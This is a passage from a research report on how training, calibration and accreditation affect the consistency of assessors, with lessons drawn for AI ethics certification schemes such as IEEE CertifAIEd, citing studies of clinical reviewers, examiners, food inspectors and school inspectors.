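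| Missing results, such as from patients who dropped out | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.52 (0.34 to 0.69) |

The two assessors trained for eight hours agreed with each other almost perfectly, while the two trained for one hour hardly agreed at all. The eight-hour pair also matched the experts more closely on all six items, but the difference was statistically clear on only two.

The pair trained for one hour gave better joint answers than their disagreements would suggest. On blinding of patients, their kappa with each other was 0.30 before discussion, but the kappa between their joint answers and the experts' was 0.81. Discussion, which an assessor working alone doesn't get, seems to have removed many individual mistakes. In the accessibility study, however, pairs of students settled on the wrong answer as often as the right one.

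The experts used the same written instructions as the eight-hour pair, and one of them had trained that pair, so agreement with the experts partly shows how well the students had learned one teacher's rules. Even so, when judging the blinding of the people who measured results, the eight-hour pair agreed perfectly with each other but had a kappa of only 0.41 with the experts. Both students probably interpreted the instructions in the same way, but differently from the experts.

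With two students in each group, it is also hard to separate the effect of the training from differences between the students. If two of the four were more careful, there was a one-in-six chance that both would end up in the eight-hour pair. The confidence intervals do not cover this risk, because they reflect the number of trials judged and not the number of students. All four students also guessed correctly which training they had received, so the one-hour pair may have tried less hard, though the students said it made no difference. Da Costa and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and recommend repeating it with more raters.

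The written instructions may have mattered more than the extra hours. According to the experiment's protocol, published under the same title (da Costa, Resta and colleagues, 2014), the eight-hour pair's instructions set thresholds for how many patients could drop out before a trial counted as high risk. The one-hour pair had to choose their own. The eight-hour pair's biggest advantage in agreeing with the experts was also on missing results.

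The same research group had used fixed rules before, in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*. Raters could accept sealed envelopes as a way of concealing the next treatment only if the envelopes were also opaque and numbered in sequence. Kappas on several items were much higher than in earlier research, and the researchers thought rules like this one were part of the reason.

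Fixed rules can also remove useful judgement. Under Cochrane's handbook, raters first consider whether a particular trial needs blinding. Da Costa and colleagues skipped this step and instructed raters to treat blinding of patients and therapists as always necessary. That was defensible for trials in which patients report their own knee pain, but it could be unfair to a trial comparing two spinal manipulation techniques, because therapists always know which one they are using.

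### Rules written for one topic

Cochrane's revised tool, RoB 2, breaks each judgement into smaller questions, but it is still hard to use. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters with substantial expertise apply it to 70 trials on many subjects. Kappa for the overall verdict was only 0.16. It was 0.45 on whether the trial had randomised patients properly, but 0.04 on whether departures from the planned treatment had biased the effect of being assigned to it. The raters blamed their difficulties partly on unfamiliar terms, the wording of the questions and their own poor knowledge of the subjects.

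Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool*, tested the tool on trials of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. Four raters judged five trials and agreed slightly less often than chance would predict (kappa −0.15). They then discussed the results and wrote instructions for answering each of the tool's questions for this condition and treatment. Afterwards, kappa was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11. Each rater's time per trial fell from almost three hours to 41 minutes.

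The rise from −0.15 to 0.11 is probably the fairer measure of what the document achieved, because it concerns the same five trials, and the other 11 may have been easier to judge. Five trials are still too few to measure kappa precisely. Producing the document, a set of rules for one medical question, also took a lot of time. Minozzi and colleagues put the discussion and writing at about 40 hours, while an earlier paper, *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2* by Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, gives about 55 hours over three months.

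Two other teams had larger gains with the same approach. Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, asked six raters to judge the risk of bias in studies that predict who will develop melanoma, a skin cancer. They first judged 20 studies using only the published guidance for their assessment tool. They then went through every item together, spent two four-hour meetings resolving their disagreements, and received a manual based on their decisions. On the next 22 studies, agreement on the overall verdict, measured by AC1, rose from 0.07 to about 0.48.

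AC1 can overstate agreement when one verdict dominates, and 81% of these studies were at high risk of bias. But raw agreement also rose, from an average of 38% to 63% between pairs of raters before training, depending on the item, to 49% to 81% afterwards. Training improved agreement most on the overall verdict and hardly at all on how studies had chosen their participants.

*Reliability of Risk of Bias Assessments of Non-randomized Studies Improves After Customized Training* (Jeyaraman and colleagues, 2021) found that the same kind of training improved agreement much more with one tool than with another. Reviewers first judged 44 studies with each tool, using 53 pages of public guidance. They then received shorter guidance tailored to their topic and judged the same studies again several weeks later. Agreement between individuals on the overall verdict rose from "poor" to "fair" with the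 tool for studies of treatments, and from "slight" to "near perfect" with the tool for studies of exposures such as pollution.

None of these three teams had an untrained comparison group, so some of the gains may have come from practice alone. Tailored rules also raise agreement only among the people who share them. Kaiser and colleagues warn that another group could agree equally well among themselves and reach different verdicts on the same studies.

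In *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026) describe the rules they wrote for assessing trials of remote therapy for alcohol and drug problems. They assumed that patients who dropped out of a trial had probably started drinking or using drugs again. A trial that counted every missing patient as a relapse could therefore earn a low-risk rating for missing results, while one that estimated the missing results statistically could not. D'Souza and colleagues say there are no general rules for such decisions. Another team could reasonably have preferred the statistical method.

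Simpler criteria might achieve as much as training. Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, argue that recent tools were designed with more emphasis on rigour than on simplicity, which may have made them less reliable. ROBUST-RCT is meant to be easier to apply. In *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, human reviewers who used it had a kappa of 0.49 before discussing their answers. That is slightly higher than Minozzi and colleagues' raters reached after 40 hours of preparation, although the two studies involved different reviewers and trials.

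### Workshops for examiners

Training has worked less well for people who judge a live performance. One trial randomly assigned 31 doctors who supervise trainees to attend a half-day workshop either immediately or after the trial had finished. The workshop used lectures, videos and group discussion to cover common rating errors, the meaning of each skill on the assessment form, how to observe trainees, and what good and bad performances look like.

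Four weeks later, the doctors rated videos of trainees with patients. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.43 among doctors who had attended the workshop, and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those still waiting to attend. The difference between the groups could easily have been chance, but the rise among untrained doctors shows why before-and-after studies need a comparison group. Without one, a similar rise among trained doctors could be mistaken for an effect of the workshop.

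The workshop did raise confidence, from an average of 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale across these doctors and 21 others who attended. The reliability of their ratings of real consultations also rose, from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after, but the typical error in a score stayed about the same. This suggests that the trainees differed more from one another in the second year, not that the doctors agreed more closely. Asking graduates of a course how prepared they feel could therefore reveal very little about how well they judge.

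*The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments* reports a similar result for surgeons. Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training before they rated trainees' stitching and knot-tying, and the training had no significant effect.

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies, some of which reported modest improvements and others almost none. The largest experiment it covers is a 2026 trial by Yeates and colleagues with 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. In a 35-minute session, examiners in the training group scored videos of one excellent and one borderline performance, then learned the expected scores and discussed them. The training did not make their scores more accurate overall, but it improved accuracy on borderline performances and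 brought the most extreme examiners closer to the rest.

If this result holds up elsewhere, a short exercise could improve the certification decisions that are most likely to be wrong. It was a secondary result, though, so it deserves less confidence than the overall finding.

Training can also make people stricter. In three of the studies that Thampy and colleagues review, trained examiners gave lower marks or failed more candidates than untrained ones. Only one of the three, by Weitz and colleagues, checked the scores against an expert standard, and the trained examiners were no more accurate. A scheme that changes its training course could therefore have two groups of assessors who apply different standards under the same title, and clients would have a reason to choose assessors from the more lenient group.

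The effect of training also depends on the type of assessment. In a randomised experiment with 75 nursing teachers, training improved agreement on a checklist but had mixed results for an overall judgement of competence. A course might likewise help ethics assessors agree on specific questions but do little for broad ones, such as whether a company is accountable.

### Frame-of-reference training

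Psychologists who study how managers rate staff have tested several kinds of training, which Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) sorted into four types in *Rater training for performance appraisal*. Rater error training warns people about common mistakes, such as letting one good quality influence every score. Performance dimension training explains what each quality on the form means. Behavioural observation training teaches people to notice and remember what they see. Frame-of-reference training teaches everyone the same standards for poor, average and good performance on each quality.

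Frame-of-reference training has the best support. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review and found that this training improves accuracy. Researchers usually measure accuracy by comparing ratings with experts' scores.

The improvement was uneven, however, and was greatest on two measures. One is the correlation, for each quality, between raters' and experts' scores across the people being rated. Because it is a correlation, it cannot show whether training makes assessors equally strict, and neither can the consistency version of the intraclass correlation.

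*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical training session, in which students learn to rate executives on qualities such as decisiveness and leadership.

1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the description of each level on the scale.
2. The trainer discusses behaviour that would belong at different levels.
3. The students watch a practice video of an executive who does well on some qualities and badly on others, and each student rates it.
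4. The group writes its ratings on a whiteboard and discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the target score for each quality and explains the reasons for it.

The privacy lawyer and the machine-learning engineer could learn the criterion "users can understand the decision" in the same way. The trainer would first explain that "users" includes rejected applicants, then show three sample rejection emails: one with no reason, one with a true but vague reason, and one that lets applicants check the facts held against them. The lawyer and the engineer would each score a fourth email and compare their scores with the target. If the lawyer gave it a 2 and the engineer a 4, they would find out within minutes rather than after a year of issuing verdicts.

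A session like this takes about 45 minutes. Gorman and colleagues combined four studies in which 471 students received either this training or a control session of about the same length. The control group heard the same definitions, but then watched a general video about assessing performance instead of practising. Because the sessions were equally long, any difference in the groups' ratings came from what they did in them. The training helped most with recognising poor performance.

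That would be valuable in a certification scheme, where fails are probably rare. But the videos were each about 15 minutes long and showed clear examples of good and bad behaviour. A 150-page file that a client has written to show its product at its best is harder to judge.

### Does more training help more?

Knowing how the effect of training changes with its length would help the people running a scheme decide whether to add a day to their course. The table shows studies that directly compared different amounts or kinds of training.

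| Study | Training compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Da Costa and colleagues | 1 hour or about 8 hours | Much higher agreement after 8 hours, with two raters in each group |
| Newble and colleagues (1980) | None, 30 minutes or 2.5 hours | No significant improvement in agreement among 18 examiners |
| Angkaw and colleagues | None, moderate or intensive | Both kinds of training beat none, with little difference between them |
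| Guerrero and colleagues (2024) | 70-minute online session, 80-minute lecture or 108-minute mock exam | Highest agreement after the mock exam, but still only slight |

*Effects of training intensity on observers' ratings* (Angkaw, Tran and Haaga, 2006) comes closest to showing how agreement changes with the amount of training. It compared observers who received no training, moderate frame-of-reference training or an intensive version. Moderate training seems to have produced most of the benefit. Untrained observers' scores were significantly further apart than those of either trained group, while scores were only slightly closer together after intensive training than after moderate training, a difference that was generally not significant. On another measure, how closely observers' patterns of scores matched, the intensive group's advantage over the untrained group was clearer than the moderate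 group's.

The effect of training length is less clear for clinical examiners. Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between length and results. Newble and colleagues may have missed a benefit from training, because their examiners rated the same videos again two months later, when any benefit may have faded, and 18 people in three groups are too few to detect a modest improvement. Six raters in Tanzania improved during a three-day programme but still often mistook excellent performances for average ones. Thampy and colleagues say in one place that a month-long programme for dental examiners improved reliability, and in another that it made no significant difference.

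Hours are probably a poor measure of training, because an hour of listening to a lecture and an hour of scoring cases with feedback can have quite different effects. When researchers tested the components of frame-of-reference training separately, repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the benefit. The taught content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate. A course made up mostly of teaching could therefore produce assessors who agree on the wrong answer.

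Guerrero and colleagues compared a mock exam with two kinds of talk, and their results also favour practice, but each group had only six raters and the mock exam took longer. Trainers also need to give convincing reasons for the expected score. In interviews with 16 examiners, Edwards and colleagues (2025) found that some dismissed the score when they thought the reasons for it were weak. Examiners also paid less attention to a video if they already knew the score, so trainees should give their own verdict before the trainer reveals the answer.

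The two groups of clinicians who rated chatbots on mental health fit this pattern. The six who got regular feedback agreed far better than the three psychiatrists who had a single 90-minute session. But the two studies differed in too many other ways to show how much the feedback contributed.

### Training and experience

Studies of research reviewers suggest that experience is no substitute for training. The four raters in Minozzi and colleagues' 2020 study had plenty of experience, but their overall kappa was 0.16. The reviewers in Jeyaraman and colleagues' study had a median of five years' experience in judging bias, but before training their agreement was poor on one tool and slight on the other. The two complete beginners in Da Costa and colleagues' study agreed far better after one day of training.

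Beginners may be easier to train because they have fewer habits to give up. Thampy and colleagues cite research on workplace assessments in which training had less influence on experienced examiners, especially when it conflicted with their own idea of competence. People who are already accurate also have less room to improve. Watari and colleagues studied 36 physical therapists and found that two 90-minute online discussions improved accuracy. The improvement was still present a month later, but the training did not help therapists who had been accurate from the start.

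Junior assessors can often agree with senior ones if they have enough support. *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* reports more than 70% agreement between junior and senior assessors on three-quarters of the items in two appraisal tools. The researchers attribute this agreement to extra written guidance, training, supervised practice, random checks by senior staff and a requirement to support every answer with a quotation. Pharmacy students who used the same two tools in *What tool do undergraduate pharmacy students prefer when grading systematic review evidence* had kappas of only 0.05 and 0.09 for the overall verdicts. The figures are not directly comparable because the first study reports raw agreement and the second reports kappa.

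Experience still matters for finding evidence, because worked examples can't teach a lawyer to spot every way that a hiring tool's stated reason for a decision can differ from the real one. Training is better suited to getting the lawyer and the engineer to apply the same standard once both have seen the problem. An employer or regulator choosing between assessors should therefore treat 20 years in privacy law as evidence of what someone will notice, not of whether they would reach the same verdict as other assessors.

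### What AI ethics courses could borrow

Most of the programmes that raised agreement covered a narrow subject, such as knee pain or melanoma, and had written rules for it. The raters judged several cases separately and then discussed their answers with an expert or with each other. IEEE's course lasts 3.5 days, longer than most of these programmes, so it has time for the separate judging and comparison that its published outlines lack.

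IEEE's mock assessment teaches candidates how to run a project from start to finish, which they need to know. But it gives them only one case, and feedback on that may not show whether a candidate is generally too lenient or has misread a single criterion. Da Costa and colleagues' students judged ten articles in less than a day. Candidates could not read ten 150-page files in that time, but they could judge ten short extracts, each with one criterion and a few pages of evidence. Several extracts should be borderline, since those are the cases on which Yeates and colleagues' examiners improved.

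The range of products is a bigger obstacle. An IEEE assessor might judge an email classifier one year and a companion chatbot the next, and rules written for the first would not help much with the second. IEEE could write separate guidance for each common type of product. For hiring tools, IEEE might specify whether a true but incomplete reason for rejection is good enough. If writing the guidance took 40 hours, as it did for Minozzi and colleagues, that would be little work for a scheme with about 300 assessors. TÜV SÜD's assessment of Digicust took about a year, so 40 hours might be reasonable even for a single product.

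IEEE could also test whether any of this works for ethics assessors by randomly assigning half of the candidates on its next few courses to spend one day on practice cases instead of some lectures. All the candidates would then judge the same unseen extracts at the end of the course and again a few months later. With twenty candidates in each group, the experiment would still be small, but it would have ten times as many raters as da Costa and colleagues' pilot.

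## What does calibration add once assessors are at work?

Calibration means checking assessors' verdicts against shared reference cases, or against each other, and correcting the differences. A scheme can keep doing this for as long as its assessors are working. A course can teach a privacy lawyer and a machine-learning engineer the same standard by the day of the exam, but an assessor's first CertifAIEd certificate lasts three years, and in that time the two may work alone, meet different clients and settle into different habits.

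Trained raters in educational testing can become stricter or more lenient within a week. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000), Congdon and McQueen followed 16 trained raters who marked writing by more than 8,000 schoolchildren over seven days. By the last day, ten of the 16 were significantly stricter or more lenient than on the first, though with so many scripts even a small change can be statistically significant. Lumley and McNamara (1995) studied raters of a spoken English test for health workers at two training sessions 18 months apart and at a later live test. The raters' strictness changed between occasions, and Lumley and McNamara concluded that the effects of training may not last long.

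Assessors' effort can also fade. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017), a review of ways to make officials more consistent, describes a study in which smartphone monitoring nearly doubled the rate at which officials in Pakistan inspected health clinics, though the benefit seems to have shrunk over time. Similarly, an ethics assessor might read 200 rejection emails in their first assessment and 20 in their tenth.

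### How the tools work

The simplest tool is a shared reference case. Senior assessors agree on a verdict and write down their reasons, and everyone else judges the same case before seeing the answer. If the engineer passes four rejection emails that the senior assessors failed, the engineer is either too lenient or has misread the criterion, and the written reasons should help show which. The weakness is that people may take more care when they know they are being tested.

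In blind double assessment, a second assessor judges a sample of live cases without knowing the first verdict. This shows how often assessors disagree, though not who is right, and it roughly doubles the work on each sampled case.

In a moderation meeting, assessors compare their verdicts, explain them, and agree on a rule for next time. They need to record their verdicts before the meeting because discussion can hide disagreement.

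Seeded cases contain a fault planted by the organisers. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to test whether screeners notice them. An ethics scheme could prepare a file in which the developer tested for bias before retraining the model, so that the test results no longer apply. Double assessment would not reveal this kind of fault if both assessors missed it.

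Proficiency testing compares whole organisations. A provider sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. ISO/IEC 17043 is the international standard for the organisations that run these tests. A common score is:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / standard deviation set for the test

A z-score more than 2 away from zero is usually a warning, and one more than 3 away calls for action. If the reference score for an AI product were 70, with a standard deviation of 5, a certification company that gave it 82 would have a z-score of 2.4. Sending the same file to several certification companies could show that a whole scheme is lenient, which the scheme's internal exercises might miss.

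Statisticians can also correct scores for strict or lenient raters. Language testers often use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each performance, the difficulty of each task and the severity of each rater together. For a pass/fail verdict on an AI product, the model would be:

log(P / (1 − P)) = quality of product − difficulty of criterion − severity of assessor

P is the chance of a pass. If quality minus difficulty is 1, an assessor of average severity (0) would pass the product 73% of the time, an assessor with a severity of 1 would pass it 50% of the time, and one with a severity of 2 would pass it 27% of the time. Once the model has estimated an assessor's severity, a scheme can work out what an average assessor would probably have decided.

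The estimates depend on assessors judging some of the same systems. If the lawyer assesses only hiring tools and the engineer only chatbots, the model cannot separate the lawyer's strictness from the quality of the hiring tools. It also corrects only for consistent severity, so it would not help where the lawyer and the engineer interpret "users" differently. If raters' severity changes within a week, as it did in Congdon and McQueen's study, a correction based on last year's verdicts may be wrong.

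### Food inspectors in Seattle

One of the few randomised experiments on calibration took place at the health department for Seattle and King County. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, designed it with Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme. They randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to peer review. Ho explains that for 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then compared scores.

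Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the two inspectors cited major health code items differently in 60% of inspections. In one restaurant, both saw Caesar salad dressing made with raw eggs but disagreed about whether it was a violation.

The health department's own account, Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), says inspectors generally agreed about the risks and differed mainly in how they recorded them. Ho adds that they also differed about how large the risks were. The 60% figure may overstate the disagreement if a difference on any one item counts. Two inspectors who agreed 95% of the time on each of 18 unrelated items would still differ on at least one item in about 60% of inspections.

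The peer-review group met every week to discuss the items that caused the most confusion, and the county wrote guidance on them. Elias's slides, *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (2017), include an exercise on a rule that lets restaurants keep some food safe by limiting how long it stays out instead of controlling its temperature. The exercise breaks the rule into five requirements, and participants identify where inspectors have discretion. Inspectors must enforce the four-hour limit for serving or discarding the food, but they have some discretion over how staff mark the time.

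Inspectors then applied the rule to short scenarios. A restaurant that labels its cooked meat correctly but cannot find its written procedures may pass the first time, with a note to check at the next visit. A school cafeteria that puts room-temperature beans on an unrefrigerated salad bar fails, because the food has to start at the right temperature. An ethics scheme could use the same method to separate requirements that bind every assessor from those that leave room for judgement.

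*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) tested whether peer review changed ordinary work by comparing more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups had carried out independently. Peer review increased the number of violations they recorded by 17% to 19%. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed, though substantial differences remained. These results are better evidence than agreement during the joint visits, when each inspector had a colleague watching.

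The experiment tested joint visits, meetings and new guidance together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A new form alone would probably not have been enough. When the county moved half of its inspection items onto a checklist in 2005, Ho, Sherman and Wyman found no detectable effect on inspectors' behaviour. It is less clear that peer review made inspections more accurate, as Ho and Sherman say it did, because more citations could mean either that inspectors caught more real hazards or that they began to cite trivial ones.

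The county has since made peer review routine. Elias estimates that this takes each inspector an extra 44 hours a year, which raises the share of the working year spent on training and quality checks from 7% to 9%.

Peer review may not prevent a whole group's standards from shifting together. After the county began displaying ratings at restaurants in 2017, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Independent contractors, who observed kitchens without reporting to the owners, found no matching improvement in food handling. Ho and Elias conclude that public ratings made inspectors more lenient. Two inspectors who had become equally lenient would still agree, so detecting the change required outside observers. Ethics assessors could face similar pressure, since a certificate is public and the client pays for the assessment.

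The county also designed its ratings to allow for differences in strictness between inspectors. It averages up to four inspections and ranks each restaurant against others in the same area, where the same inspectors usually work (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021, *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*). Ranking within areas only makes sense if restaurants in different areas are about equally safe. An ethics scheme could not safely rank each product against others judged by the same assessor, because developers may choose their assessor and each assessor sees few products.

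### Two inspectors in one school

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, tested whether inspectors agreed on a verdict about a whole organisation. Its *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) covers one-day inspections of primary schools that Ofsted had previously judged good. An inspector could decide that the school was still good, that it might now be outstanding, or that there was too little evidence to confirm it was good. Either of the last two decisions led to a full inspection.

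Two inspectors visited each school on the same day. Both attended the opening meeting with the head teacher, though only the lead inspector took part in the discussion. They were then supposed to work separately and email their decisions to a regional office before talking to each other.

Ofsted wanted about 80 schools but arranged 54 tests. Eight head teachers opted out, regional offices cancelled 17 tests, and three schools turned out to be too large. Ofsted discarded two of the remaining 26 tests, one because the inspectors had discussed the school's data beforehand and the other because a safeguarding concern cut the test short.

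The inspectors agreed on 22 of the 24 schools, or 92%, with a weighted kappa of 0.795. At one of the other two, both inspectors heard the same presentation by the school's leaders, but one thought the school might be outstanding while the other was not sure it was still good. At the second school, the inspectors had interviewed different people.

Agreement seems to have grown during the day. Both inspectors recorded a first impression at 20 of the schools, and their impressions matched at 15. Three of the five pairs who differed agreed by the end. Ofsted attributes this to the range of evidence the inspectors gathered. If that is right, ethics assessors have a good reason to look beyond the client's own account. But contact between inspectors may also have helped. At one of the four schools with an observer, the two inspectors carried out activities together and discussed their decision before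 submitting it.

The inspectors had three options, although Colin Richards, a former school inspector, argued in the education magazine Tes that they had faced only a binary choice. He said two ten-year-olds would agree on such a choice about half the time, but kappa allows for agreement by chance. Still, the inspectors agreed only once that a school might be outstanding, so the study provides little evidence about whether they could tell good schools from outstanding ones.

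*Requires Improvement* (Richmond, 2019) reports a different criticism from Russell Hobby, who then led a head teachers' union. He argued that if inspectors disagreed about 8% of all schools, around 2,000 might have received a different judgement from another team. That goes further than the evidence, because neither of the two disagreements behind the 8% figure was about a final grade. At one school, both inspectors wanted a full inspection but for different reasons, and at the other they disagreed about whether to have one. Both schools remained good after a full inspection.

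Richards's other main criticism, that every inspector in the study was a permanent employee, has held up better. According to Richmond, freelance inspectors outnumbered permanent ones by about nine to one. Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023), in *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?*, later found that permanent inspectors were harsher than freelancers. FFT Education Datalab (2023), in *How do Ofsted inspection judgements vary between OIs and HMIs*, cautions that Ofsted may send the two groups to different kinds of school, but doubts that this explains the whole gap. Ofsted's test could not have detected the gap, because it never paired a permanent inspector with a freelancer. If IEEE ran a similar test, it should pair assessors who qualified under the old rules with those who qualified under the new ones.

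### How many cases does a check need?

The Ofsted study was also small. Suppose an AI ethics scheme compares an assessor's verdicts with reference verdicts on 20 cases and finds 17 matches, or 85%. The assessor's long-run rate could be a good deal higher or lower. One standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed agreement, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

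| Matches | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 22 of 24 (Ofsted's result) | 92% | 74% to 98% |
| 64 of 80 (Ofsted's planned sample, at the 80% it expected) | 80% | 70% to 87% |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |

A 20-case test can identify very poor assessors but will misclassify some others. If the pass mark is 17 out of 20, an assessor whose long-run agreement is only 70% will pass about 11% of the time, and one with 90% agreement will fail about 13% of the time. If an assessor narrowly fails, the scheme should therefore test them on more cases before withdrawing their credential.

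A single mock assessment, such as the one in IEEE's Master Class, provides far less information, because an assessor who agrees with the reference verdict only half the time could still match it on one case.

The 20 verdicts in a mock assessment are weaker evidence of consistency than their number suggests, because they all concern the same product. An assessor who misunderstands how the product works may misjudge several criteria as a result. If the correlation between verdicts on the same file is 0.3, then 20 of them provide about as much information as three independent verdicts (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3)). A scheme should therefore not treat one mock assessment as proof that someone judges consistently. Twenty short extracts from different files would be a much better test.

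### An exercise for an AI ethics scheme

A scheme such as CertifAIEd could run an exercise like this every year:

1. Five senior assessors separately judge a collection of short extracts, each covering one criterion. If at least four agree, and the fifth accepts their reasons, the verdict becomes the reference. The scheme keeps the other extracts for discussion.
2. Every working assessor judges 20 extracts that have reference verdicts, alone and online, and notes the evidence behind each verdict. Ten are the same for everyone, so that the scheme can compare severity. Three contain planted faults, and a few come from earlier years, to check for drift.
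3. Assessors meet in groups of about six to discuss the extracts that divided them most, including some with no reference verdict. The scheme adds any new rule to its guidance and states whether assessors have discretion.
4. The scheme chooses a second assessor for a random sample of live assessments. This person starts from the client's description of the product and draws up a separate list of criteria before seeing the first assessor's list. Both then judge the evidence against the final list.
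5. The scheme publishes agreement for each criterion, with the counts of passes and fails.

At 15 minutes an extract, the second step would take five hours. A two-hour meeting would bring the total to seven hours, much less than the 44 that King County added. Over a three-year certificate, each assessor would judge 60 extracts. If an assessor matched the reference on 51 of them, the 95% interval for their agreement rate would be about 74% to 92%. That is still wide, but far more informative than one mock assessment.

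The fourth step matters because extracts cannot show whether two assessors would choose the same criteria. Few products go through full certification, so the scheme could assess all of them twice at first. It could then do the same for a sample of the cheaper "basic reviews".

The shortage of certified products matters less for the rest of the exercise. Vienna's 150-page case alone could supply dozens of extracts, and the scheme could also use abandoned assessments and invented products. The scheme would need a good mix of products.

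Clients may object that their files are confidential. The scheme could ask in the original contract for permission to use anonymised extracts. A second assessor could sign the same confidentiality agreement as the certifier, who already sees the file. If removing names would not hide a well-known product, the scheme could rewrite the evidence to describe a fictional company.

AI systems also change, so if a developer retrains a hiring tool between two assessments, the assessors could reach different verdicts and both be right. Reference cases avoid this because the file stays the same. For live cases, both assessors should examine the same version and the same records, preferably in the same week. Ofsted sent its inspectors on the same day partly because a school that has just been inspected is better rehearsed for the next visit. The scheme would also have to review its reference verdicts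 whenever it changed its guidance, or it might conclude that assessors had drifted when they were following the new rules.

The hardest objection is that many ethical questions have no agreed right answer. The scheme can still score assessors on questions where it allows them no discretion. For trade-offs, it could check whether assessors found the relevant evidence and gave reasons, and report how their verdicts split.

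The people running the scheme might be tempted to drop these disputed extracts because they lower its agreement figures. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) warns against a similar temptation in school inspection. Inspectors would probably agree more often if they only answered a standard list of yes-or-no questions, but most people would not consider that a good way to judge the quality of education.

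## What does certification or accreditation of assessors guarantee?

Clients see an assessor's title, and sometimes the logo of an organisation that endorses it, but they rarely see how the assessor's verdicts compare with anyone else's. The endorsing organisation is usually part of a chain in which each organisation checks the one below it.

PECB tests people who audit companies' AI management systems and certifies those who meet its requirements. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), Britain's national accreditation body, has accredited PECB, which means that UKAS judged it a competent and impartial certifier under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. National accreditation bodies recognise one another's decisions through an agreement that Global Accreditation Cooperation has run since January 2026.

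PECB is therefore the only organisation in the chain that assesses the auditor. UKAS checks PECB's exams, records and procedures, but does not judge whether the auditor's verdicts on companies are right. A certifier can also follow ISO/IEC 17024 without seeking accreditation, but then no outsider has confirmed that it follows the standard.

### Courses, people, systems and products

ASTM E2659, a standard from ASTM International, covers certificate programmes that teach people something and then test whether they learned it. Certification under ISO/IEC 17024 is a claim about what someone can do now, wherever they learned it, so the certifier has to renew it and be able to withdraw it. Accreditation bodies can accredit both kinds of programme, so the word "accredited" on a certificate does not show which kind it is.

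IEEE offers people one credential that seems to be a certification and another that looks more like a course certificate. The first, the CertifAIEd Professional Certification, involves an exam and expires after three years, as certification normally does. The second, the Lead Assessor credential, goes to people who complete the Master Class, even though lead assessors are the ones who judge products.

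Certifying a person is different from certifying a product or a company's management system, and international standards set different rules for each kind of certifier.

| What receives the certificate | Standard for the certifier | What the certificate means |
|---|---|---|
| A person | ISO/IEC 17024 | The person met a scheme's competence requirements |
| A management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | The organisation has the policies, roles and procedures that a standard requires |
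| A product | ISO/IEC 17065 | The product met set criteria |

An organisation can be accredited for one of these and not the others. UKAS accredited BSI to certify companies' AI management systems, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), and BSI (2026) announced a similar accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body. BSI also teaches a course for lead auditors, but these accreditations concern its audits of companies, not the qualification it gives people.

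### What a certifier of people has to do

ISO and IEC, the international organisations behind the standard, published its third edition, *Conformity assessment* (2026), in March 2026. It has the same clause headings as the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), and the opening definitions differ only in small edits, such as "specific groups of people" in place of "specific population". An earlier ISO/IEC draft, from February 2025, sets out the rules on exams and renewal.

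Under the February draft, a certifier must start with a job analysis, which lists the job's tasks and the competence each one needs. The certifier then uses this analysis to set the prerequisites, exam content and renewal interval. For a CertifAIEd assessor, the tasks would include agreeing on the scope, sorting people's concerns under the four suites and deciding when the evidence is good enough. If the analysis listed that last task, the certifier would find it hard to defend an exam consisting only of multiple-choice questions about the syllabus.

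Different sittings of the exam have to be comparable in content and difficulty, so that a candidate's result doesn't depend on which one they take. The certifier also has to collect evidence, such as exam statistics, and periodically confirm that the exam is still fair, valid and reliable.

When an exam requires examiners to use their judgement, for example in marking a mock assessment, the final draft requires the certifier to monitor how reliable and fair those judgements are and correct any problems. ISO/IEC suggests watching examiners at work, reviewing their reports and asking candidates for feedback. It does not suggest having two examiners mark the same candidate separately, which would be a more direct check.

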